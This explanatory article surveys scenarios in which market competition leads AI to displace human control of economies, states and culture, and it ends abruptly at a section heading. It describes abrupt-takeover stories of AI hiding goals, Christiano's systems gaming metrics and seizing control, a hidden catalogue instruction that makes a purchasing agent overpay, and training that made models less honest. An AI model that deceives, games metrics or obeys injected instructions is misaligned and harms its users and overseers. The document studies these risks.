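# How AI could come to dominate the economy and society through ordinary market competition

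## What a market-driven scenario is

In a market-driven scenario, firms, governments and households each adopt artificial intelligence (AI) because it is cheaper or better than what they had, and their combined choices leave people with little influence over how society works. AI could come to run much of the economy and public life this way without a coup, a war or a sudden leap in its abilities. Researchers on AI risk have worked out several versions of this scenario and disagree about where it leads. General audiences have begun to hear of it too, for instance through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026).

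### One purchasing department

Suppose a mid-sized manufacturer has a handful of buyers who order gloves, screws, packaging and other consumables from a few hundred suppliers. The firm gives them an AI agent, a language model that can operate other software and carry out a task over many steps. At first the agent only drafts purchase orders. *Flowr* (2026) describes such a system for supermarket chains. The system works out order quantities from stock levels and demand forecasts, compares suppliers on price, quality and reliability, and sends each draft to a person for approval.

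After some months the buyers notice that they almost never change a small order, so the firm lets the agent place those orders itself. A worked example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets the limit at 50,000 Indian rupees per order, somewhat over 500 US dollars. When stock runs low, the agent compares quotes, chooses one based on price and delivery, and buys. Procurement Magazine (2026) describes a commercial product from the company ORO that already lets purchases below a set risk threshold go through automatically and sends only the exceptions to people.

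Next the agent chooses the suppliers and bargains with them. Revilla and Saenz, in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, describe companies moving towards this in stages, from AI that assists a negotiator to AI that closes the deal within set limits. In their examples, Walmart's AI settles restocking terms for low-margin goods without human approval, while at the shipping company Maersk a human expert still approves the final agreement. Software makers are trying to automate the whole purchasing process. Lagonsin (2026), in *Levelpath launches Ranger AI for autonomous procurement*, reports on a product that its maker says can run purchasing from the first request to payment, with people overseeing selected decisions.

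Each step makes sense to the manager who takes it. Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about a fifth of them had signed standard terms, often without any negotiation. In *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues explain that extra human buyers would have cost more than they brought in. Much of the negotiating done by Walmart's software was therefore new, and it may not have replaced any buyers.

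The manufacturer's rivals are doing the same. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) lists Boeing and BP among the large buyers that have specialist AI firms manage their negotiations. A company that still has a person handle every order pays more for its supplies and charges its customers higher prices. Suppliers that face automated buyers start using agents too.

Liang and Xu studied what happens when both sides delegate by running 9,840 negotiations between language models. A buyer with private knowledge of demand bargained over quantity and payment with a seller that lacked it. The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of cases. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle tier in 0.6% and the strongest in none. Human review of the contracts therefore prevents real losses when the model is weak but catches almost no losses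 of this kind when it is strong, so a manager who then drops the review saves money. The experiment was simpler than real purchasing, since the models received the payoff formulas in their instructions, but it suggests that better agents will make human approval harder to justify on cost.

People at the firm who no longer make the deals can still strongly influence them through the agent's instructions, as long as they understand what those instructions do. How patient the instructions told each agent to be explained 90% of the variation that the experiment's design could produce in who got the larger share of the gains.

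After a few years, AI agents buy from other AI agents across the whole industry. The remaining human buyers set limits and read exception reports, and few of them could explain why their firm uses one supplier rather than another. No manager chose this arrangement, since each only had to decide whether the next step would save money.

Nothing in the story so far is a catastrophe, and supplies are probably cheaper. The evidence covers the early steps much better than the late ones. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone run AI negotiators "at scale" and that the resulting terms are binding. But the Maersk example shows that a company can do this and still have a person make the final decision.

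### The contrast with abrupt takeover

A market-driven scenario is one in which AI gains influence through many ordinary commercial and product decisions, with no single decisive event. These decisions span purchasing, lending, hiring, product design, public administration and the household. *Gradual disempowerment*, an overview from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the usual sequence. A financial firm's AI trading systems beat human traders, or a politician wins elections with AI advisers, and competitors copy their success. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI, and the share price falls because the AI had the better business strategy.

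A market-driven scenario differs from an abrupt takeover, in which AI systems seize control in a short time, usually by deception or force. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, attributes takeover accounts to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Joseph Carlsmith, among others, and gradual accounts to Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Jan Kulveit, among others. In a typical takeover story, an AI system has goals that conflict with its developers' goals, hides this while it is weak, and acts once it can win. In a market-driven scenario, AI systems come to dominate through competition. They may do exactly what their users ask, and the scenario doesn't require hidden goals or betrayal.

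Much safety research tests whether a model deceives its overseers or has dangerous abilities, but a purchasing agent could pass every such test and still replace a human buyer because it is cheaper. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) therefore argues that managing gradual loss of control depends in large part on factors outside the model, namely how society integrates AI and whether people's basic needs are met.

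The two kinds of scenario can overlap. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told 80,000 Hours that he thinks a mixture is most likely. In this mixture, people's connection to the state weakens for a while, perhaps until much of the military runs on AI, and then a coup or some other fast loss of control follows. On this view, the gradual part matters even to people who worry mainly about takeover, because it removes those who could have resisted.

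Many authors call these scenarios "gradual", meaning that they have no decisive event, but the process can still be fast. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that it is gradual only compared with the standard takeover story, and that the whole process might take a handful of years rather than generations.

### Tasks, decisions and income

Economists distinguish automation, in which AI does a task in place of a worker, from augmentation, in which AI helps a worker do it. The same software can do either. The drafting agent augments buyers if it lets each of them handle twice as many suppliers and strike better deals, but it automates their work if the firm keeps the same suppliers and dismisses half its buyers.

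Delegation means giving an AI system the authority to decide, rather than only using it to carry out a task. While the agent drafted orders for a buyer to approve, the firm had automated a task without delegating any decisions. It began to delegate when it let the agent place small orders, even if every buyer kept a job. A firm can also delegate in practice without changing who has formal authority, as when a buyer approves several hundred drafts a day without reading them.

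The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work. The rest goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, software, land and company shares. When an AI agent replaces a human buyer, the money that paid the buyer's wage goes to software fees, higher profits or lower prices. If this happened across the economy faster than new work appeared, the labour share would fall. The labour share matters because most people depend mainly on work for their income, and because the need for their work gives them bargaining power with employers and governments.

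### When sensible choices add up badly

Aligned AI is AI that does what its user or owner wants. Today's systems don't do this reliably. In the worked example with the rupee limit, a supplier hides an instruction on its catalogue page telling the agent to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent obeys and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. Firms have strong reasons to fix such faults. Market-driven scenarios are mostly about what happens after they succeed, because society as a whole might not serve people even if each system serves its owner.

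Economists call it a collective action problem when each party acts sensibly but all end up worse off. Suppose two rival firms each earn 10 a year while both keep people in charge of purchasing. If only one delegates purchasing to AI, it undercuts the other and earns 12, while the other drops to 6. If both delegate, each earns 8, because prices fall, neither has an edge, and both have lost staff who understood the suppliers. Each firm earns more by delegating whatever its rival does (12 rather than 10, or 8 rather than 6), so both delegate and earn 8 instead of 10.

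The firms in this invented example lose, but their customers gain from lower prices. Ordinary competition often works this way, and societies usually welcome it, so competitive pressure alone does not show that the outcome is bad. The argument must also identify a loss that prices don't reflect, such as the loss of the public's ability to change course.

Duvenaud gives the example of online video. Viewers regret the time they spend on clickbait, and producers know they are making it, but a producer who switches to longer educational material loses views. Giving every producer a loyal AI would not change that incentive. Duvenaud concedes that aligned AI would also help people see trouble coming and coordinate against it, and he calls this the biggest reason for hope. But people have often seen a war coming and failed to prevent it, and he says it is unclear whether better coordination would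 outweigh competitive pressure.

### How much people lose, and for how long

"Disempowerment" can refer to very different outcomes. Under relative disempowerment, people stay well off or grow richer, but their share of influence shrinks. Under absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet even their basic needs or affect the decisions that govern them.

Workers' share of income can fall while the amount they receive rises, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60 of them, a labour share of 60%. If AI raises output to 500 while the labour share drops to 20%, workers receive 100, two thirds more than before. If the labour share drops to 5% instead, they receive 25, less than half of what they had. Whether they can afford food then depends on what they own and what the state pays them.

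*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the lasting loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's course and of any realistic way to restore it. Under this definition, people might remain prosperous throughout. Delegation alone does not count as permanent disempowerment, because people may keep effective rights to decide, replacements for the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

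Lock-in is a state of affairs that has become very hard or impossible to reverse. In the first month, the manufacturer can switch off its agent and lose nothing. Some years later, it could still go back, but it would have to hire and train buyers, rebuild relationships with suppliers whose own systems are built to deal with an agent, and survive with higher costs than rivals that kept their agents. How much harder reversal becomes over time, for a firm and for a whole country, is largely an empirical question.

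All of these accounts are scenarios, meaning that they describe what follows from stated assumptions. One example is *AI 2027*, a detailed story of rapid AI progress published in 2025. A forecast instead gives the probability of an outcome, such as a 10% chance that it happens by 2040. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against mistaking a vivid scenario for a forecast, and add that evidence for one step in a pathway does not automatically support the rest. For example, Walmart's negotiating software is good evidence that firms will delegate small purchases, but weak evidence about who will control governments.

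### The main views and what divides them

Four views organise most of the debate:

- Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures have served people largely because they needed people's work, and will serve them less as AI replaces it.
- A second group expects automated companies to outcompete those that answer to people, as in the researcher Andrew Critch's story of a "production web" of firms that trade mainly with one another.
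- More optimistic writers hold that ownership, public transfers and AI loyal to its users can keep people secure even if their work loses its value.
- Sceptics about the pace expect adoption to be slow, and expect voters, regulators and customers to push back long before people lose control.

Opinions on the size of the danger vary just as widely. Gradual disempowerment is the greatest worry of Jay Chooi, who runs a company that evaluates robots in the workplace, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*. 80,000 Hours considers the problem potentially very important but is very uncertain how likely it is.

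Much of the disagreement is about three questions, one of which is whether human work will keep its value. If employers still need people for work that machines cannot do as cheaply, most people will keep both their income and their leverage.

Market-driven scenarios also differ in whether people hand over decisions as well as tasks. An economy in which AI does most of the work but people set its aims and check the results is very different from one in which people approve whatever the AI proposes.

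The last is whether people could reverse the change if they came to regret it. A society that can take authority back can experiment with delegation and correct its mistakes. Without that ability, even a small yearly loss of influence accumulates.

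## The view that institutions stop serving people once they no longer need them

In January 2025 Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, David Duvenaud and three other researchers set out the idea of gradual disempowerment in a paper of that name. They presented a shorter version, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the main AI research conferences. They argue that institutions serve people largely because they need people, so even AI that does exactly what its owner wants could lead institutions to serve people less.

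### Explicit and implicit control

People control institutions explicitly when they deliberately steer them, for instance by voting or choosing which companies to buy from. They can also control institutions implicitly, without having to intend it, because an institution that depends on people's work has to keep them alive, reasonably skilled and willing to cooperate. For example, a government funded by income tax collects more when its citizens are healthy and well educated, whatever its leaders think of them.

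A strike combines explicit and implicit control. The strikers make an explicit demand, but the employer gives way only because it needs their work. If it could immediately replace them with software, the strike would achieve little. Kulveit and colleagues think people tend to overlook implicit control because no one has seen a society without it.

Their argument consists of six claims, which differ in kind:

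| Claim | Kind |
|---|---|
| Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees this. | Historical |
| People keep these institutions in line explicitly, and also implicitly, because the institutions depend on human work and thought. | Historical |
| If the institutions come to depend less on people, both kinds of control weaken and outcomes may drift away from what people want. | Political and economic prediction |
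| Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively. | Economic prediction |
| The institutions influence one another, so a failure in one makes failures in the others worse. | Historical in part, but the size of the effect is a prediction |
| If enough of them fail together, people can no longer command resources or influence events, and may be unable even to sustain themselves. | Prediction about the end state |

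All of these also depend on the economic prediction that AI will outcompete people at almost everything institutions now need them for. If it does not, people keep their implicit control over institutions and the argument does not apply.

If the prediction is right, the argument rests mainly on the claim that institutions serve people because they depend on them. If elections, courts and customs are enough on their own to keep institutions serving people, a society could automate nearly all its work and remain free. If they have worked only because rulers needed taxpayers and soldiers, keeping the vote will not be enough to protect that freedom. History makes this hard to settle because such safeguards and rulers' need for people have nearly always existed together.

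Institutions have not always treated people well, even when they depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states have seized property and revoked rights, and that ideologies have driven people to genocide, all while rulers still needed human workers. They argue that dependence nonetheless limited how badly people could be treated, because societies that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. On this account, AI would remove that limit, and people would lose a protection that has often been weak but never completely absent.

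### The economy

The paper's economic argument starts with the United States, where consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces) and workers receive about 60% of national income. Firms pay workers because they need their labour, and workers spend most of what they earn. Firms compete to make what workers want to buy, so wages also give workers a large influence over what the economy produces.

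When AI takes over a job, part of the money that went to wages may return to households as lower prices or dividends. The rest pays for chips, electricity, data centres and whatever the owners of AI want to buy. Total output doesn't have to fall, because investment and government purchases count towards GDP just as groceries do. An economy could therefore keep growing while a shrinking share of its output goes to ordinary households.

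Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures on firms to make this replacement. One is competition, the same pressure the manufacturer faced after its rivals had automated their purchasing.

AI labour is also easier to scale. A company that wants a hundred more experienced buyers has to find them or spend years training them. Once an AI system can do the job, the company can run a hundred copies as soon as it has the computing power.

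Governments regulate AI less than they regulate labour. Employers must follow rules on minimum wages, working hours and dismissal, and in most countries they pay taxes on each salary. Suppose a worker earns 50,000 dollars and the employer pays another 8,000 in payroll taxes and insurance. An AI system that does the same work for 55,000 costs more than the worker's wage, but it saves the employer 3,000 dollars because the employer no longer pays those taxes and insurance.

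Investment in human skills may also fall, even before AI is good enough to do the work. A student who expects software to replace accountants within ten years will probably study something else. Accounting firms, expecting the same, train fewer juniors. Ten years later skilled accountants are scarce and expensive, so firms buy the software even if it is worse than the accountants they might have trained.

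Some of these pressures would be much easier to remove than others. A legislature could end the tax advantage in a single budget, and it could pay for training. But it cannot stop software from being cheap to copy, and it has little power over competitors abroad.

People could become economically disempowered in relative or absolute terms. In the relative case, suppose output grows from 100 units to 1,000 while household spending grows from 70 to 200. Households consume almost three times as much, but their choices direct only 20% of the economy, down from 70%. A consumer boycott that would once have ruined a large company might now barely affect its sales, because most of its customers are other companies.

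Absolute disempowerment requires people to lose access to things they need. Households have to bid against AI-run businesses for land, energy and raw materials. If a family's income rises from 40,000 to 60,000 dollars while the cost of its housing, food and heating rises from 30,000 to 75,000, the family becomes destitute even though the economy looks prosperous. Kulveit and colleagues note that keeping people well takes a substantial share of the world's resources, so they consider even human extinction a plausible result.

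Relative disempowerment would become absolute only if most people owned little, governments failed to redistribute, and AI businesses' demand for energy and land outran the supply. Critics of the paper reply that shareholders are people too, and that owners with loyal AI advisers would be unlikely to let their companies starve them. This reply is weaker for people who don't own shares.

### Culture

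The cultural argument treats ideas, stories and customs as things that spread and compete. Until recently, a custom could survive only if people found it worth remembering and passing on, so practices that badly harmed their followers tended to die out. The Shakers, for example, a Christian group in the United States that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have only a handful.

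One AI system can now write an article that a second ranks highly and a third uses as training material, without any person having found it worthwhile. Ideas can then spread without people passing them on, so a harmful idea could keep spreading after it had stopped benefiting anyone. People might also spend much of their time with AI companions and get more of their opinions and tastes from them than from each other.

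Existing incentives would make this worse. Culture already rewards some things people don't endorse. Duvenaud's example is clickbait, which both viewers and producers regret, and which better AI would make more effective.

Human attention still limits the process, because advertisers and politicians who want to reach people must offer them something they will look at. The cultural part of the argument is the hardest to test, since economists can measure workers' share of income every year but there is no comparable measure of how well a culture serves its people.

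### The state

States need citizens to pay taxes, to serve as soldiers and police, and to run the administration. Even a dictator depends on many people for these things, and they can refuse. Taxpayers can hide their income, soldiers can decline to fire on a crowd, and officials can delay orders or leak them to the press. Citizens rarely use these powers, but rulers have to take them into account.

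AI could make governments less dependent on people for tax revenue, enforcement and administration. If companies replace most of their staff, the state would rely on taxes on AI profits rather than on wages. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that such a state would have little incentive to ensure its citizens are represented. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance reduce the number of people whose obedience a government needs. An AI system that replaces officials in processing benefit claims or tax returns will not leak documents to expose a shameful policy unless its developers have designed it to.

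*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how people could keep their voting rights and formal authority while automated processes make the real decisions. In its account, public attention goes to whatever causes the most outrage, which makes human deliberation look inefficient. Officials therefore hand more decisions to AI, and people lose the skills they would need to check those decisions, until no one can contest them.

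A parliament could plausibly become ceremonial in this way, but the process can stop at several points. A legislature that notices it has lost expertise can hire experts, provided that some still exist. It can also lose the habit of challenging decisions long before it loses the ability to do so, which is the more serious loss.

As in the economy, the loss could be relative or absolute. A government might keep providing excellent hospitals, out of conviction or custom, even though citizens could no longer make it do so. Or it might decide that the hospitals are an expense with no return and close them.

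### How one domain weakens the others

People who are losing ground in the economy could defend themselves by voting to tax AI or to require human staff in certain jobs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this defence weakens as the economy changes, because economic power shapes both politics and culture.

Suppose a parliament considers a law requiring a human to review every rejected loan application. Banks with fully automated lending are more profitable than the rest, so they can spend more on lobbying and on advertisements warning that the law would raise interest rates. Voters learn about the dispute mostly through AI systems that select their news. The finance ministry collects less tax on wages every year and worries about losing the banks' taxes. The law fails, and the automated banks gain customers and have more money for the next campaign.

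Mass unemployment could also increase the pressure on institutions to serve people, because it would give voters a strong reason to act while they still had their votes. Economic crises have often strengthened political movements. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the danger and coordinate to stop it, and they answer "not necessarily". This shows that resistance might fail, but not that it would fail in every country and for good, which permanent disempowerment would require. Sceptics expect the public to push back much earlier.

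### The comparison with oil

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a narrower argument in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays that focuses on money and power and mostly leaves culture aside. They argue that states and large companies look after ordinary people both because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten those in power through elections or revolt. AI that replaces labour removes the first reason.

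They compare the result with a rentier state, a country whose government lives mainly on income from a natural resource such as oil. Such a government can neglect its schools because educated citizens add little to its revenue. Economists speak of a "resource curse" because many resource-rich countries grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. The Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth an estimated 24 trillion dollars in the ground, yet about 73.5% of its people lived on less than 2.15 dollars a day in 2024.

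People would prefer a human to do some jobs. Most parents, for instance, may still want a human teacher for their children, but Drago and Laine argue that this wish counts for little if parents have no income and the state has no financial reason to fund schools.

Drago and Laine would conclude that the curse had taken hold if taxes on AI companies approached the share of state revenue that oil supplies in Norway (about 30%) or Saudi Arabia (75%) in other countries. By comparison, taxes on all companies made up 11.5% of government revenue in 2022 in the average member of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries.

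People who hold this view expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, which gives governments a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and its army. AI would keep improving and could eventually do that work too.

### What resource-rich states show

Rulers with similar oil incomes have treated their people very differently. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2024) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, far below the Middle Eastern average. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period, and most people remained in abject poverty.

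Accounts of AI risk sometimes overlook this difference. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, lists Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty. Oman's record on child mortality is very hard to reconcile with that description.

Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats that rulers face. Where subversive movements could bring down the regime, as in Oman in the 1960s and 1970s, the ruling elite used welfare to win over the population. These rulers didn't need their citizens' taxes, but they feared a revolt. This fits the second reason Drago and Laine give for looking after people, and it means that losing economic value does not by itself lead to neglect.

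Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would make a government with advanced AI protect its people. Such a government could detect nearly every plot and use autonomous drones to put down an uprising. A ruler who has bought off the public can also go back to repression once the danger passes. The crucial question for an autocracy would then be whether the public could still threaten it by force, and evidence on state budgets does little to answer that.

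Oil's effect on political freedom is better established than its effect on living standards. In a review of the research, Ross (2015) reports that every successful move to democracy since 1960 took place in a country whose oil and gas income was no higher than Mexico's. A meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil had a clear negative effect on democracy. Oil has this effect mostly by helping existing autocracies survive, and other minerals usually don't have it.

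Researchers most often explain this by a "rentier effect". Oil money lets a ruler cut taxes while spending more on public services and on favours for possible rivals, so fewer people demand a say in government. Under this mechanism, people lose influence while receiving more from the state, so oil is better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment.

A field experiment in Indonesia tested part of the mechanism on 1,863 villagers. According to Ross, villagers in a "taxation" condition monitored their officials more closely afterwards, while those in a "windfall" condition did not. So taxation seems to make citizens more demanding. The experiment could not test whether untaxed citizens also become less important to their rulers.

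The timing of the oil effect is a problem for the comparison with AI. Countries with and without oil were equally likely to become democratic between 1960 and 1979, but after 1979 countries without oil were almost three times as likely to become democratic as those with it. Ross attributes the change to governments in developing countries, which took over their oil industries from foreign companies in the 1970s and began to collect the money themselves.

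Private companies receive most AI revenue today, as foreign companies received most oil revenue before the 1970s. If the pattern held for AI, the political effect would depend on how much of that revenue governments captured. Low taxes on AI companies would leave the money and influence with their owners, while high taxes could make the state dependent on AI revenue. This complicates the proposal in *Position* to tax AI use, since governments could come to rely on that tax as some have relied on oil revenue.

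Oil also lies under a particular territory, and whoever governs that territory can charge for the oil. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) points out that AI companies instead present AI as something every country can grow. In practice many countries would rent it from foreign suppliers. If those suppliers' products replaced local workers, the government would lose income tax and gain little in return. It would be more like the government of a poor country than that of an oil state, and might still want to help its people but lack the means.

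Some researchers doubt that oil harms democracy at all. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used data going back to 1800 and found that changes in a country's oil income did not predict later changes in its democracy. Critics replied that a high level of oil income can protect a regime even if a sudden increase has no immediate effect, and that analyzing the years after 1980 separately reverses the result. Ross finds the critics more convincing, but he co-wrote one of the replies. Even if the critics are right, a pattern that holds only after 1980 is a weak basis for predicting the effects of AI.

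### Democracies with oil

The evidence on democracies is mixed. Some of the studies Ross reviews find that oil makes them more stable, others find no effect, and a few find that it helps those with strong institutions and harms those with weak ones. Within countries, windfalls tend to keep local politicians in office longer. In Brazil, mayoral candidates were also less educated where the local government received more money from outside.

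In *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, Masi and Ricciuti (2019) built a "synthetic" twin for each of 12 countries, using a weighted average of countries without a comparable oil shock. They chose the weights so that the twin matched the real country's earlier record on democracy, income and similar factors. The estimated effect in any later year is the real country's democracy score minus the twin's.

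Democracy ended up 8% below the twins' level on average. India and Colombia, which were already highly democratic, showed no significant change. Masi and Ricciuti conclude that the effect depends on how democratic a country is beforehand.

Their study supports the comparison with AI less directly than it may seem. They measured what happened after oil discoveries had peaked, and suggest that rulers then tightened their control over a resource that was becoming scarcer, whereas AI revenue would presumably be growing. It is still encouraging that established democracies resisted, but two countries are a small sample.

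Norway is the best-known example of a country that escaped the resource curse. When it found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a capable civil service and little corruption. Its national fund now holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 per inhabitant. Drago and Laine accept that good government let Norway escape the curse, but they doubt that many countries could copy it quickly.

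Many rich countries, however, would already have elections and courts when AI arrived, much as Norway did when it began producing oil. Norway's experience suggests that explicit control can hold when a government gets much of its revenue from a source other than its people's work. But Norwegians still pay most of their state's revenue, staff its ministries and serve in its army. No oil state has stopped depending on its people for all three, so we cannot tell from oil states whether democracy would survive if AI ended all of that dependence.

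### Collapse as a different end point

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, also describes a gradual route to catastrophe, but hers ends with a collapse. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she contrasts a "decisive" hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system causes one overwhelming event, with an "accumulative" one. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI weaken society's ability to recover from shocks, until a triggering event causes an irreversible breakdown.

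The harms come from many AI systems, each affecting its own part of society, and these harms then amplify one another. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which each emission is minor but their combined effect may be irreversible.

A scenario set in 2040 illustrates the idea. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals use hijacked household devices to attack power and communication networks. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, and governments busy with their own emergencies fail to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into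 larger wars.

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, unemployment is one of several strains that make society fragile. In the scenario from Kulveit and colleagues, it removes institutions' reason to serve people, and those institutions may then run extremely well for someone or something else. This could happen without a cyberattack or a blackout. The power grid might be more reliable than ever, and data centres might get priority for electricity.

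One objection is that humanity has recovered from the collapse of past civilisations. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing COVID-19, which quickly turned from a regional outbreak into a global emergency. The pandemic shows how fast a crisis can spread, but most economies were growing again within a few years, so it is weak evidence that a global collapse would be permanent.

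Kasirzadeh also concedes that the thresholds at which society would become too fragile are unknown, and proposes using simulations and monitoring to find early warning signs. Useful signs of a collapse would include blackouts, market crashes and falling trust in institutions. But governments could come to draw most of their revenue from AI companies and stop needing their citizens' work without any of these signs appearing.

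## The view that automated companies outcompete those that answer to people

Kulveit and colleagues ask how institutions would treat people they no longer needed. Three earlier essays, published between 2016 and 2021, developed the argument that competition would lead companies to operate without people at all. A company that waits for human approval loses business to one that doesn't, so the companies that survive are increasingly the ones people have the least influence over.

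### A company with no people in it

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, described such an economy in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor of the batteries wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. The company exists to make a profit, but everyone involved wants that profit for some purpose outside business.

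The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with software, and each change makes it more profitable. An automated investment fund buys its shares. Finally, it stops making car batteries and instead supplies the trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, companies could open mines and build railways, and the economy could grow quickly by all the usual measures, even though nothing it produced would reach a person.

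Removing the owners and customers is much harder than removing the staff. A company saves money by replacing workers, but its money comes from shareholders and customers. Alexander saw this difficulty. The first companies have to sell to people, the next ones to companies that sell to people, and so on, so every chain of sales should end with a person. So should every chain of ownership, and nobody has a reason to finance companies that serve no one.

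Alexander suggests that such companies might still arise by accident. For example, one company could buy mining robots and sell steel, while another buys steel and sells mining robots. The two could keep expanding by trading with each other even if nobody else wanted their products. He says he doesn't know whether a whole economy could form a loop like this. He gives a small real example in which two pricing algorithms reacted to each other until the asking price of a book on fly genetics passed $20 million, though an asking price has little effect until somebody pays it.

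Long supply chains might also cause companies to drift away from what people want. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from the final consumer, and each slightly misjudges what the next one needs, the mine could end up doing something useless. If each layer got 99% of its customer's wishes right and the errors accumulated, only about 37% of the consumer's wishes would reach the mine. Real supply chains correct many of these errors, because a supplier that misjudges its customers loses orders.

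Alexander also expects automated companies to be very hard to regulate. He imagines ride-hailing software that takes payment in cryptocurrency and pays strangers for the computing power it runs on. A government could arrest the programmer, but to stop the service it would have to arrest all the drivers and passengers. Mines and factories would be easier to regulate because a government can find and seize them.

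Alexander expected superintelligent AI to arrive before an entire economy could form around weaker systems, so he did not offer any of this as a forecast. The ascended economy is roughly what he would expect if AI could do human work and the economy grew fast, but AI did not suddenly improve itself beyond human control.

### Pursuing what can be measured

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives a more general reason why companies might stop serving people. In the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019), he argues that AI will make it much easier to achieve goals that people can measure quickly, but will help less with other goals.

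Suppose a campaign wants Bob to vote for Alice. It can try many messages on voters like him and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is much harder, because nobody can quickly check whether the advice was good. Machine learning works by trying a huge number of options and scoring them, so it improves persuasion faster than it improves advice.

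Institutions already rely on measures that only roughly track what people want from them. Christiano expects the two to come apart as AI gets better at raising the score:

| What people want | What the system pursues | How it might eventually raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that provide value | Profit | Manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft |
| Investments that give their owners real influence | Wealth on paper | Advisers who convince investors that they are having an impact |
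| Less crime | Fewer complaints and a stronger feeling of safety | Hiding police failures and suppressing complaints |
| Laws that solve problems | Laws that seem to solve problems | Making it harder for citizens to notice the problems |

At first people would spot such failures and fix the measures. If a police force hid complaints, an independent office could start counting them. But Christiano thinks the whole system would eventually become too complex for people to repair by themselves. They would then need AI to design the repairs, and would have to judge that AI by some measurable result too.

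People might never all agree that something had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for a while. Some countries might slow down, but they would quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

Christiano was describing what happens if researchers fail to build AI that tries to do what its operators want. In the comments on his essay, he wrote that his median expectation was for them to succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also thought the slow decline might last only roughly a year before AI systems seized control outright. His scenario is therefore closer to Duvenaud's mixture of gradual and abrupt change than to a purely market-driven one.

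Profit is an imperfect measure even of what a company's owners want. In a survey experiment with a representative sample, *What Do Shareholders Want?* found that only 7% of respondents would vote for a firm to pursue nothing but profit.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training AI to win customers makes it less honest. The title alludes to an essay by Alexander, who uses "Moloch" as a name for whatever keeps a system going when everyone in it hates it. El and Zou had two small language models write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and another AI model played an audience of 20 characters, who each chose between them. El and Zou then trained the models on the versions that most of the audience preferred, and tested them on new items.

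Training usually made the models more persuasive and somewhat less honest, even though they had instructions to stay truthful. In one version of the training, the model Llama won about 56% of sales contests against its untrained self, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. The model Qwen won about 57.5% of its social media contests, while the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Real people also chose the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

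These results support Christiano's mechanism, but the effects were mostly small. Nearly all the sales pitches remained accurate, and Llama's social media posts contained less disinformation after training. The experiment can't show whether the dishonesty would keep growing over years of competition or whether customers and courts would punish it.

Competition between AI providers can also help people. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) models a user who deals with several AI systems whose goals differ from hers. In most simulated cases, adding a second system significantly improved the worst result she could get.

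The two findings are compatible because competition serves customers well when they can tell whether they got what they wanted, and the audience in El and Zou's experiment could not check the claims. Either way, competition for customers protects people only while companies need human customers.

### The production web

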